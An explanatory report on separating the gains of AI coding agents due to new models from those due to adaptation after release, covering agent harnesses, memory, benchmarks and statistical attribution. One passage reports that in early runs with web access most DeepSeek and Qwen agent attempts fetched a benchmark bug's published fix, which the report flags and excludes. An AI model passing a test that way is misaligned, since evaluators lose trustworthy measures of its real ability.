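# How much of the improvement in AI coding agents comes from new models and how much from adaptation during deployment

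## What a coding agent is made of and how it can improve

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The model searches the code, edits files and runs tests over many steps, and the person who asked for the work may look only at the finished change. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the Cursor code editor.

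A coding agent can improve when its company replaces its language model with a stronger one. It can also improve without a replacement model. Developers can rewrite its software, users can add written instructions, and the agent can store notes about earlier work. Cursor also retrains its model on users' reactions. Both kinds of change can happen at the same time, so if a product fixes more bugs in October than in April, either may be the cause. Separating their effects first requires knowing an agent's parts and which of them can change.

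### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop's code gives each customer a delivery date, but the date is one day too late for orders placed on 28 February of a leap year. A developer describes the bug in a sentence or two and asks the agent to fix it.

The model chooses what to do next. It is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. It only takes in and puts out text, so the software around it, called the harness (many sources say "scaffold"), opens files and runs programs on its behalf. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, the project's own rules and the developer's request. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a search for the word "delivery" in the repository, which holds the project's code and its history. The harness runs the search and appends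 the matching lines to the text. Using those lines, the model proposes to open a file, then to change the date calculation, then to run the project's tests. One test fails, so the harness appends the error message, the model proposes a correction, and the tests pass. The model then puts out a closing message instead of another action, which ends the loop.

InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, where a loop takes the user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or a reply. Everything that accumulates during the loop is the context, which must fit within the model's context window. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines this window as the maximum number of tokens, or word fragments, that a model can use in one call, input and output together. Each new prompt includes the earlier messages and tool calls,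 so an agent that makes hundreds of calls in one turn can fill the window. The harness therefore has to select what to keep and what to shorten or drop.

The session improves the shop's code but leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the same developer reports a similar fault next week, the agent will have to learn about the project again unless it has access to a record of what it learned this time. Such a record is called the agent's memory.

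In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and adopted the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", in which the harness is everything except the model. They divide it into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, coordination between agents, and ways for users to extend it. The size of these parts varies widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline, has roughly 100 lines of code and a single tool, the command line, and deliberately omits coordination, while Claude Code has 43 separate tools. Barbaste and colleagues also warn that "harness" has a second meaning, because an evaluation harness is the software that runs a finished agent through a set of test tasks.

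The model and harness are partly separable. The command-line version of Codex works with any model that its standard interface can reach, according to InfoQ. But *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a deployed agent may use several models of different cost and ability, with the harness choosing among them. It also argues that an agent's quality comes from the combination of model and harness. The harness determines what the model can observe, which actions it may take, where long-term state is stored and how the agent recovers from a failure, and people can change the harness at any time.

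### Five ways to change after release

After a model is released, an agent built on it can still change in five ways, which differ in who makes the change and how widely it applies.

| Form of change | Who makes it | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness update | The agent's developer | Until a later version alters it | Everyone who runs the new version |
| Project instructions and skill files | Users, teams or their organisation | Until somebody edits or deletes the file | One person, one project or a whole organisation |
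| Memory written by the agent | The agent, from corrections and past work | Until the agent or a user removes the note | Later sessions that load the note |
| Learning within one long task | The agent, as it works | Until the task ends, unless the agent saves something | That one task |
| Weights updated from use | The developer's training system, with users' behaviour as the signal | Until further training or a new model displaces it | Everyone whose requests go to the updated weights |

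Even a small harness update can matter. Many projects keep a file called AGENTS.md with instructions for coding agents. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code could first read this file directly in version 2.1.277. A team that had such a file but no equivalent in Anthropic's own format could install the update and give the model its build commands and conventions without changing any weights. Engineers also use experience from deployment to improve the harness. InfoQ reports that some of Codex's methods for managing context originated in bugs that users reported.

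Users can adapt a coding agent themselves by writing instruction files. In Claude Code the main one is a plain text file, CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. Anthropic advises users to add a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review shows that the agent lacked information it needed. A file in the repository applies to everyone on the project, one in a user's home folder applies to all of that user's projects, and administrators can install one on every machine in a company. Longer procedures go into skill files, which load only when the user calls for them or the model selects them as relevant. The model may not follow any of these instructions, because they enter its context like any other text. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file because the model follows long files less reliably. Instructions can also become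 outdated, and Claude Code has a command that checks the files for problems, including instructions written for older models.

An agent that writes its own memory saves people that work. In Claude Code's "auto memory", the model writes notes based on a user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, it keeps one set of notes per repository and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes into each session. Notes beyond that limit are left out of the opening prompt and have no effect unless the model reads them later.

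An agent can learn within a task without saving anything for later tasks. Halfway through a long repair, the context contains failed attempts, error messages and the layout of the code, and the model takes account of them in its later proposals. Live-SWE-agent, a research system, also writes and revises small tools while it works on a problem. If the harness deletes those tools afterwards, the agent starts the next task without them.

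The last form changes the model's weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this with Composer, its in-house coding model, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Cursor deploys a checkpoint (one saved state of the weights), collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it, and turns the users' responses into reward signals. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new checkpoint for regressions, and deploys it if it passes. One round takes about five hours. Speed matters because Cursor wants to train each checkpoint on data produced by that checkpoint or a nearly identical one. Reinforcement learning on older data would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

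These forms also differ in how easy they are to undo. A user can find one misleading note and delete it. A faulty rule in the harness affects every task that passes through it, but engineers can revert the code. Bad weights are harder to undo because going back to an earlier checkpoint also discards every other change in the newer one. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, gives this difference as one reason why products mostly adapt through notes and files. The largest group of surveyed methods, 51 of the 108, also changes memory, skills, tools or context, while 43 change the harness or the organisation of the work and 14 change weights.

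### The survey definition, and a wider one

Zhou and colleagues also give the most precise definition of an agent that improves through its own work. They write the agent at round *t* as *A*ₜ = (*S*ₜ, *H*ₜ, *θ*ₜ), where *S* is its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), *H* is its architecture (the harness, the workflow and any division of labour among several agents) and *θ* is the model's weights. Each run on a task produces a piece of software, a record of the actions taken, and feedback such as test results. An update procedure uses the record and feedback to produce a candidate for *A*ₜ₊₁. If the candidate is accepted, it becomes the agent. Otherwise, *A*ₜ stays as it is.

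An agent counts as self-evolving if a change to it meets four conditions. The change must be to a component of the agent, not to the program it is working on. The system must generate the change from coding experience. The agent must use the change in later work; storing it is not enough. Finally, tests under comparable conditions must show that the agent performs better than it did before the update.

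In-deployment adaptation here refers more broadly to any lasting change to an agent after its model's release, other than replacing the model, that affects how well the agent does later work. This includes changes that don't come from the agent's own experience, such as an engineer's fix to the harness or a rule that a user typed by hand. It also includes a memory that makes the agent worse, because an account of net gains has to include losses.

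This report defines adaptation more narrowly than Zhou and colleagues do on one point. They accept reuse within the same task, so Live-SWE-agent's tools can count under their definition even if the agent keeps nothing after the repair. Here, learning within a task counts only when the agent keeps something for later work. Otherwise, every agent that reads an error message and tries again would be adapting, and the term would cover ordinary problem-solving.

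### Where adaptation ends and a new model begins

Developers often use feedback from one version of a product to train the next. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this practice with continual learning, using an imaginary product called CodeBot. Normally, people use CodeBot for months while its weights stay fixed, and the developers eventually gather feedback, then train, evaluate and deploy CodeBot v2. Under continual learning there is no v2, because the weights change as users accept, reject or correct suggestions, and the model at month six differs from the one evaluators tested.

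A model trained on usage data and released often falls between these two. A blog post, *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, imagines Anthropic collecting successful Claude Code sessions, adding them to the training of its next model and releasing a new model every month. The post concludes that this would not be continual learning. This report agrees, and counts any separately trained and released model as a successor, whatever its training data. It does so because the lessons from use arrive mixed with everything else that changed in training, and Zhou and colleagues observe that a provider's release can rarely be traced to any one user's coding experience. The drawback is that some of what agents learn in deployment is credited to new models.

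Frequent small weight updates from live use, such as Composer's five-hour rounds, count as adaptation. Composer 2.5 counts as a successor model, even though Cursor built it on the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor trained it further with harder and more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods, and released it under its own version number. Enough small updates might add up to as much as a release, and a company could move gains from one category to the other by changing how it ships them. This is a reason to ask how a developer trained the weights before looking at the version number.

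A model may also be trained in the harness it will later work in. Cursor's *Composer* describes training in which the model used the product's own search and editing tools to solve problems in large codebases. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk on the subject, the training environment is meant to reproduce the live agent's choices as closely as possible, including whether tool calls run one after another or in parallel. The resulting model is still a successor, because it was trained before release, but part of its advantage may depend on those particular tools and shrink in another company's harness. Guo and colleagues expect more of this "co-evolution", with planning, checking and recovery from errors moving from the harness into the weights.

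Providers sometimes replace a model's weights without announcing it or changing the name, which makes improvements hard to attribute from outside. Cursor updates Composer openly, but so often that two people who use it a day apart may be using different weights. Such a change is adaptation if the new weights come from small updates on live use. If they come from a separate training run, it is a new model, even if the name stays the same. When the provider doesn't disclose where the weights came from, the gain can't be assigned to either source, and a study that claims to have held a hosted model fixed is relying on the provider's word.

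### What the main benchmarks ask of an agent

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of test. One kind, which includes SWE-bench and its relatives, uses real problem reports from software projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and the changes the projects made in response. The agent receives a report and the repository as it was before the fix, and must produce a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. Hidden tests check whether the patch works, and the agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks for which its patch passes.

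Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and a task to complete from start to finish, which can take many commands and involve installing, configuring or repairing programs. Its tasks vary more than SWE-bench's, and an executable check tests the outcome at the end.

These tests usually consist of separate tasks, and the agent starts each one with no memory of the others. Researchers call such runs stateless, and call a run stateful if the agent keeps what it learned from one task to the next. A stateless score can reflect a new model or a rewritten harness. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, it cannot show whether a lesson from one repair helps with a later one, so memory that an agent builds up during deployment cannot raise the score.

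## How to divide a gain between model and adaptation

Suppose a coding agent fixed 40% of a set of test bugs at launch and fixes 60% a year later, after a change of model and a year of adaptation. To divide the 20-point gain between the two, an experimenter needs two more scores: one for the old model with the year's adaptation, and one for the new model without it. Those combinations may never have been on sale. With invented numbers, the four resolve rates might look like this.

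| | Without adaptation | With adaptation | Gain from adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Newer model | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| Gain from the newer model | 15 | 10 | |

According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), separating the effects of model and harness requires testing at least two models with each of two harnesses. The same design works for a memory or a set of rules, provided that both models receive the same adaptation. If engineers retune the harness for the new model before testing it, the new model's score includes a change that the old model never received.

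### Order and interaction

The split depends on which change is counted first. Counting the model first credits it with 15 points (40 to 55) and adaptation with the remaining 5 (55 to 60). Counting adaptation first credits each with 10 points (40 to 50 for adaptation, then 50 to 60 for the model). Both splits use correct measurements and add up to 20 points, but the model's contribution is three times adaptation's in the first and equal to it in the second.

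They differ because of the interaction, which is the effect of adaptation on the newer model minus its effect on the older one, here 5 − 10 = −5 points. A negative interaction could arise if the agent's notes mostly warned against mistakes that the newer model no longer makes. The interaction would be positive if the newer model could use a tool that had only confused the older one. Zhang and colleagues give another reason to expect interactions, which is that a harness that makes the model check its work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one.

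We can avoid choosing an order by averaging over both. The model then gets (15 + 10) / 2 = 12.5 points and adaptation gets (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5. These are their Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. As *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, the Shapley value averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. It is the only rule for sharing credit that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never changes the result gets nothing, and a contributor's share in a combined game is the sum of its shares in the separate games. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses this method to divide a forecasting error among three component models without picking an order for swapping them.

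The average gives half of the interaction to each side (15 − 2.5 and 10 − 2.5), so products with different interactions can have the same split. In another product, the old model might score 40 with or without adaptation, while the new one scores 45 without it and 60 with it. The split is again 12.5 points for the model and 7.5 for adaptation, but a team that kept the old model would gain nothing by adapting it, compared with 10 points in the first product.

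*CO-GRAFT* (2026) reports a real case of this kind in search agents with four roles, where some roles received newly trained weights and the others kept the original ones. In an agent based on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, training the reasoning role alone added 0.1 points, but the role's Shapley value was 10.3, nearly all of it from combinations with other roles. A study that reports the averaged split should therefore also report the interaction, or simply the scores for all four combinations of model and adaptation.

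Parts of adaptation can also work against each other. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five harness components with a small model. On 100 mathematics problems, the agent with all five components answered 24% correctly, while the best combination of three answered 43%. Tool use had a Shapley value of about +19 points, and planning had one of about −6. A single figure for "adaptation" would combine these gains and losses. Separating them requires many tests because each added component doubles the number of combinations. A full experiment on the model plus the five forms of adaptation would need 64.

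### Points, odds and months of progress

The size and even the sign of the interaction can depend on the scale. Resolve rates cannot exceed 100%, so an agent that already fixes 92% of tasks can gain at most 8 percentage points. Suppose adaptation raises an old model from 80% to 88% and a new one from 92% to 97%. The old model gains 8 points and the new one gains 5, an interaction of −3 points. But adaptation removes 40% of the old model's failures (from 20 to 12 per 100 tasks) and over 60% of the new model's (from 8 to 3), so by that measure it helps the new model more.

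Analysts often handle the ceiling with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success: logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). It has no upper limit and stretches differences near 0 and 100%. In the example, adaptation adds 0.61 to the old model's logit and 1.03 to the new one's, so the interaction changes from −3 points to +0.43 logits. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues use this scale in *Just a Wrapper?*, a study of how much scaffolds matter, because a gain from 94% to 95% often represents more underlying ability than a one-point gain near 50%. On the logit scale, the gain from 94% to 95% is nearly five times as large as a gain from 50% to 51%.

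The choice between points and logits matters less for middling scores. In the grid of 40, 50, 55 and 60, the interaction stays negative on the logit scale and the model's averaged share is still about 62%. A company that cares about the number of bugs fixed may reasonably prefer points. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of harnesses and models on private coding tasks, planned to use a logistic model, which works in logits, to test the interaction between the two. A test in points could give a different answer on the same data.

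Neither scale makes gains on different benchmarks comparable, since a point may be easy to earn on one and hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting gains into training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Their "compute-equivalent gain" takes four steps:

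1. Measure the performance *p*₁ of a model trained with compute *C*₁.
2. Measure its performance *p*₂ with the improvement added.
3. Estimate the compute *C*₂ that would bring a model to *p*₂ without the improvement.
4. Divide *C*₂ by *C*₁.

A technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 if the improved model matches one trained with five times the compute. One technique that Davidson and colleagues surveyed was used in Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Its gain was therefore more than 20, and the extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5.

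They drew on published results and had limited confidence in each estimate. They also noted that a technique may help in one domain, while more compute helps in many. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, typically helped larger models more, but they did not try to quantify such interactions. The gain from a technique measured on one model may therefore differ on a larger successor. Their category is also wider than adaptation, because it includes the fine-tuning that taught InstructGPT to follow instructions. This report counts such training before release as part of the new model.

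Gundlach and colleagues make a similar conversion using price instead of training compute. In their strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so the saving was worth "roughly two years of model progress". That figure depends on which general-purpose harness they used as the baseline, and a weaker one would have made the saving look larger.

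A gain from adaptation can also be expressed as months of model progress. Suppose the successor in the invented grid arrived after ten months and raised the unadapted score by 15 points. Models then improved by 1.5 points a month on average, so the gain from adaptation equals almost seven months of model progress on the old model and just over three on the new one. A forecast can use this unit directly, but the conversion depends on how fast models improve. If successors with the same gains start to arrive twice as often, the same adaptation gain equals half as many months.

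### Differences between agents and growth over time

Many studies compare agents available at the same time and report how much of the variation in scores comes from the model and how much from the harness. These results are a poor guide to the causes of improvement over time. Ten companies might use the same model in ten different harnesses, with scores from 30 to 50. If they all switch to the same successor each year, adding 10 points to every score, and leave their harnesses unchanged, the harness explains all the differences between companies in any given year but none of the growth. Conversely, if every harness improves by 10 points a year, harness work produces growth without changing the gaps between companies.

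Even when researchers compare agents at a single point in time, the relative contributions of model and harness depend on which agents they include. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. But they had chosen models with similar positions on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from minimal to fully equipped, and both choices raised the ratio. They don't claim that it holds generally.

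*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite in agents that did scientific tasks. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. The study compared only two scaffolds, while its three models included a 2024 version of GPT-4o and the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tested eight models and four harnesses on various benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. These results can all be correct for the samples they came from.

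The division can also depend on how a study treats the interaction between model and harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates the effects of the model, the harness, their interaction and the variation between repeated runs, but its "harness share" includes the interaction as well as the harness's own effect. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), leaving out one model reduced the estimated interaction between a different model and a harness called Goose from 4.6 points to 1.9.

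Explaining improvement over time requires testing both last year's model and this year's with each year's harness. Gundlach and colleagues' regression on leaderboard data attributes more variation to scaffolds than to models, but they acknowledge that they have too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds have improved.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A coding agent can fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next even when nothing has changed. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. If two agents are run only once each, a 3-point gain from one to the other may therefore be luck.

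*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an agent's score as √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the agent's resolve rate and *n* is the number of independent tasks it attempts once each. At a 50% resolve rate on 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 14 points either way. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 10 points. With 50 separate tasks in each cell of the invented grid, the −5-point interaction would have a standard error of 14 points. Even the model's averaged share of 12.5 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 26.

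To plan a larger test, researchers choose the smallest difference they want to detect, δ, and the probability of detecting it if it exists (the test's power). With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, each arm needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ² independent runs, where *p* is the resolve rate. For a 3-point difference around a 50% resolve rate, that is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0009, or roughly 4,400 runs per arm. An interaction is harder to detect because it combines the noise of four scores instead of two. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 3,100 runs per cell, twice as many as each arm needs for an ordinary difference of that size.

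Running the same tasks in both arms reduces the number of tasks needed. Some bugs are hard for almost any agent and others are easy, and comparing the arms task by task removes this shared variation. Only tasks that one arm passes and the other fails then count towards the difference, so the comparison needs about 7.85 × *d* / δ² tasks, where *d* is the share of tasks on which the arms disagree. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this disagreement on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two models in the same harness disagreed on 26% of tasks at the median. One model in two harnesses disagreed on 13%, as did two identical runs. At those rates, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,300 tasks for a change of model and 1,100 for a change of harness. The figure for models agrees with *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which found that pairing roughly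 halves the variance of a difference on many benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. Liu and Han calculate that one run per arm on 445 of them would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time, whereas 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Repeated runs average out the chance variation between attempts, but they can't remove the variation that comes from which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. If task difficulty is evenly spread and scores are moderately correlated, Miller's formula gives about 3,900 tasks to detect a 3-point difference with one attempt per task in each arm, about 1,260 with ten attempts, and 969 even with unlimited attempts.

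Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that nine full runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point gain, and 36 runs are enough to detect a 1-point gain. These estimates account only for variation between runs, so they apply only to comparing agents on the 500 tasks tested. A claim about software work in general must also account for the choice of tasks, as Wang argues.

In a memory experiment where an agent keeps notes across 50 consecutive tasks, one bad note near the start can affect every later task, so the results are not 50 independent observations. The experimenter has to repeat the whole sequence, preferably with the tasks in different orders, and treat each sequence as one unit. Miller describes "clustered" standard errors, which account for related questions. On one reading test, they were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

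### What else has to stay the same

A large sample doesn't help if the cells differ in anything besides model and adaptation. Zhang and colleagues list differences in task order, the execution environment, the scoring script, the model's interface settings and the rules for stopping a run. Four other conditions can produce a false gain.

An adapted agent may do better because it spends more tokens, for instance by trying several fixes. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, in one harness, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, while at least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of tasks. An agent that made five attempts and could recognise a successful one would gain 18.5 points without having learned anything. Both arms of a comparison should therefore have the same token budget, or the study should report cost next to the score.

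Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through a problem before it acts, should also be the same in every run being compared. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in one Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in two other harnesses. The exact figures are unreliable, since an 11-point fall on 45 tasks is only five tasks, but researchers who let this setting vary could mistake its effect for an interaction between model and harness.

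Tool versions need the same care, because an automatic update during a test can change the agent. Liu and Han recorded the releases they used and treated DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a separate model from the version it replaced. They also found that the search tools in OpenCode, an open-source harness, download a program on first use. The download would have failed in their offline tests, so they installed the program beforehand.

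SWE-bench uses old bugs whose fixes are public. In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the project's own fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network traffic except calls to the model. Without such a block, a newer model that is better at finding the published fix would appear better at programming, and so would an adapted agent whose notes recorded where to find it.

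## Successive models tested in the same harness

A researcher can isolate a new model's contribution by running successive models in the same harness on the same tasks, with no memory of earlier work. The results fill the column without adaptation in the grid of four scores. Several organisations have published such series, and all show large gains. But the harness, settings and tasks varied more within these series than a reader would assume from the scores.

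### SWE-bench Verified in a minimal harness

Guo and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified, many of them from mini-SWE-agent, the research baseline that gives a model only a command line. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models, has a later series in the same harness. These are the resolve rates for Anthropic's models, in per cent:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent (Guo and colleagues) | mini-SWE-agent (Vals AI) | SWE-agent with tools (Guo and colleagues) |
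|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | – | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | – | 72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6 | – | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 76.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 78.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0 | 82.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 88.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 97.0 | – |

The rate rose by 29.2 points, or about 2 points a month, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.4 points higher in SWE-agent with tools, a harness that adds editing tools to the command line, than in mini-SWE-agent. That difference equals about five months of new models at the pace of the series, but it didn't come from harnesses improving over time, because SWE-agent is the older harness and mini-SWE-agent is a stripped-down version of it.

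The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lacks one of its four scores because nobody in this collection ran Opus 4.7 in SWE-agent with tools. All four scores are available for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. The newer model added 12.1 points in the minimal harness and 9.2 in the richer one, while the richer harness added 10.4 points to the older model and 7.5 to the newer. Averaged over the two orders in which the model and harness could be changed, the model accounts for 10.7 points of the total gain and the harness for 9.0. Changing both added 2.9 points less than the sum of their separate gains. This difference has a standard error of about 4 if the four runs are treated as independent, so it may be zero. A minimal harness could still make new models look somewhat better than a rich one would, because it leaves out help that the older model needed more.

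Guo and colleagues warn that the scores come from different sources and that model snapshots, reasoning settings and retry budgets don't always match. Reasoning effort alone can account for a small change in score between models. They list Opus 4.5 at 76.8% with extended thinking, but its score in the same source is 74.4% with medium reasoning. This 2.4-point difference is larger than the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

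Vals AI ran all the models itself, which removes some of these differences, and its series extends to newer models. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 scored 69.0%, GPT-5.5 82.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. Most of the later improvement came on harder tasks. On the 42 tasks that human annotators expected to take one to four hours, Opus 4.5 solved 40%, Opus 4.7 64% and Opus 5 90%. On those expected to take less than 15 minutes, the three models solved 88%, 90% and 98%.

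Higher spending explains at most part of this improvement. Vals AI uses each provider's default settings but raises the token limit to its maximum, so a newer model can work longer. The average cost per task rose from $1.05 for Opus 4.5 to $2.42 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic charged the same price per token for both, so Opus 4.7 presumably used far more tokens to gain its 5.6 points. Opus 5 then gained another 15 points at the same token price, with an average cost of $1.29 per task.

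### Whether mini-SWE-agent itself changed

SWE-bench's maintainers run mini-SWE-agent for their own leaderboard, but the harness changed between releases 1.x and 2.x, and they say results from the two are "not necessarily comparable". In 1.x the harness searched the model's written reply for a command. In 2.x the model issues commands through tool calling, the structured format that providers train their models to use. In 1.x the maintainers also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. They stopped setting it in 2.x.

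Both changes could affect one model more than another. A model trained heavily on tool calls might do better in 2.x than its programming ability would suggest. The maintainers record the release used for each leaderboard score, and they avoid tuning the harness to raise scores. Guo and colleagues don't list releases, so readers can't tell which scores in their table came before the change and which came after.

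The survey's series probably combines scores from two test operators. Six of the later scores, including those for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are identical to Vals AI's, while the earlier ones differ. The differences between the two sources' scores for the same model give a rough idea of the error from combining them. Gemini 3 Pro has 74.2% in the survey and 76.4% at Vals AI, and DeepSeek V3.2 has 70.0% and 67.6%. An error of 2 or 3 points is small compared with the 29-point rise, but it is larger than several of the differences between neighbouring models.

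The February 2026 scores are at least independent, because the maintainers ran the current models themselves instead of using numbers reported by the laboratories (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Other leaderboards have had larger breaks in comparability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes in *SWE-bench Verified* that it "significantly upgraded" its own harness in February 2026, so the difference between an Epoch score from 2025 and one from the summer of 2026 may reflect that upgrade as well as the model.

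### Terminal tasks, code questions and refactoring

Newer models also score higher on work other than fixing reported bugs. Guo and colleagues give scores for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers varied command-line tasks. In the Terminus 2 harness, GPT-5 scored 35.2%, GPT-5.2 54.0% and GPT-5.3-Codex 64.7%. In OpenAI's own harness, Codex, GPT-5 scored 49.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 13.3 points higher, compared with a gain of 18.8 points in Terminus 2. The Codex comparison isolates the model's effect less well because OpenAI keeps updating the product, and different submissions may have used different versions.

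SWE Atlas, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tests three other kinds of engineering work: answering questions about how a codebase behaves when it runs, writing tests for untested features, and refactoring code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes 284 such tasks from 18 open-source projects. To succeed, a refactor must pass both tests and a language model's check against a list of requirements written by engineers, such as removing the old code.

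Raghavendra and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, released between August 2025 and April 2026, on 30 tasks of each kind. Each release scored higher than the one before on all three kinds. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports that over the whole period, scores rose from about 17% to about 49% on questions about code and from under 20% to about 45% on refactoring, and more than doubled on writing tests.

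With only 30 tasks of each kind, the differences between successive models are uncertain. The full 32-point gain on code questions is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. If each model had made one attempt per task, the gain would have a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 54 points. The paper doesn't name the harness used for this series, so it may have changed between models.

The larger experiment in the same paper does name its harnesses, and it provides a complete grid on all 284 tasks, with three attempts at each:

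| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Gain from Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.9 | 41.9 | 3.0 |
| Gain from the newer model | 7.1 | 7.0 | |

Some of the best available evidence on a single change of model comes from a team that tested Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. The new model added about 7 points in either harness. The main flaw is that Opus 4.7 ran at a higher reasoning setting, so some of that gain may be due to extra reasoning. The gain also differed more between harnesses on particular kinds of work. On refactoring, Opus 4.7 gained 13 points in Claude Code and 9 in mini-SWE-agent, while on test writing it gained about 2 and 7. These differences may be due to chance, because there are only 70 refactoring tasks and 90 test-writing tasks.

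### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the ceiling on resolve rates by measuring the length of task that a model can handle. It first records how long skilled people take over each task in a suite, most of which involve software. Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success *p* to the human time *t*:

logit(*p*) = *β* (log *h* − log *t*)

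Here *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of one hour means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In that edition, the horizon doubled every 89 days for models since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting method, which reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude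 Mythos Preview.

METR considers 50% time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a horizon requires tasks of about that length, some that the model passes and some that it fails, but the suite has few tasks that take a person more than 16 hours. For a model that passes nearly all the shorter tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them.

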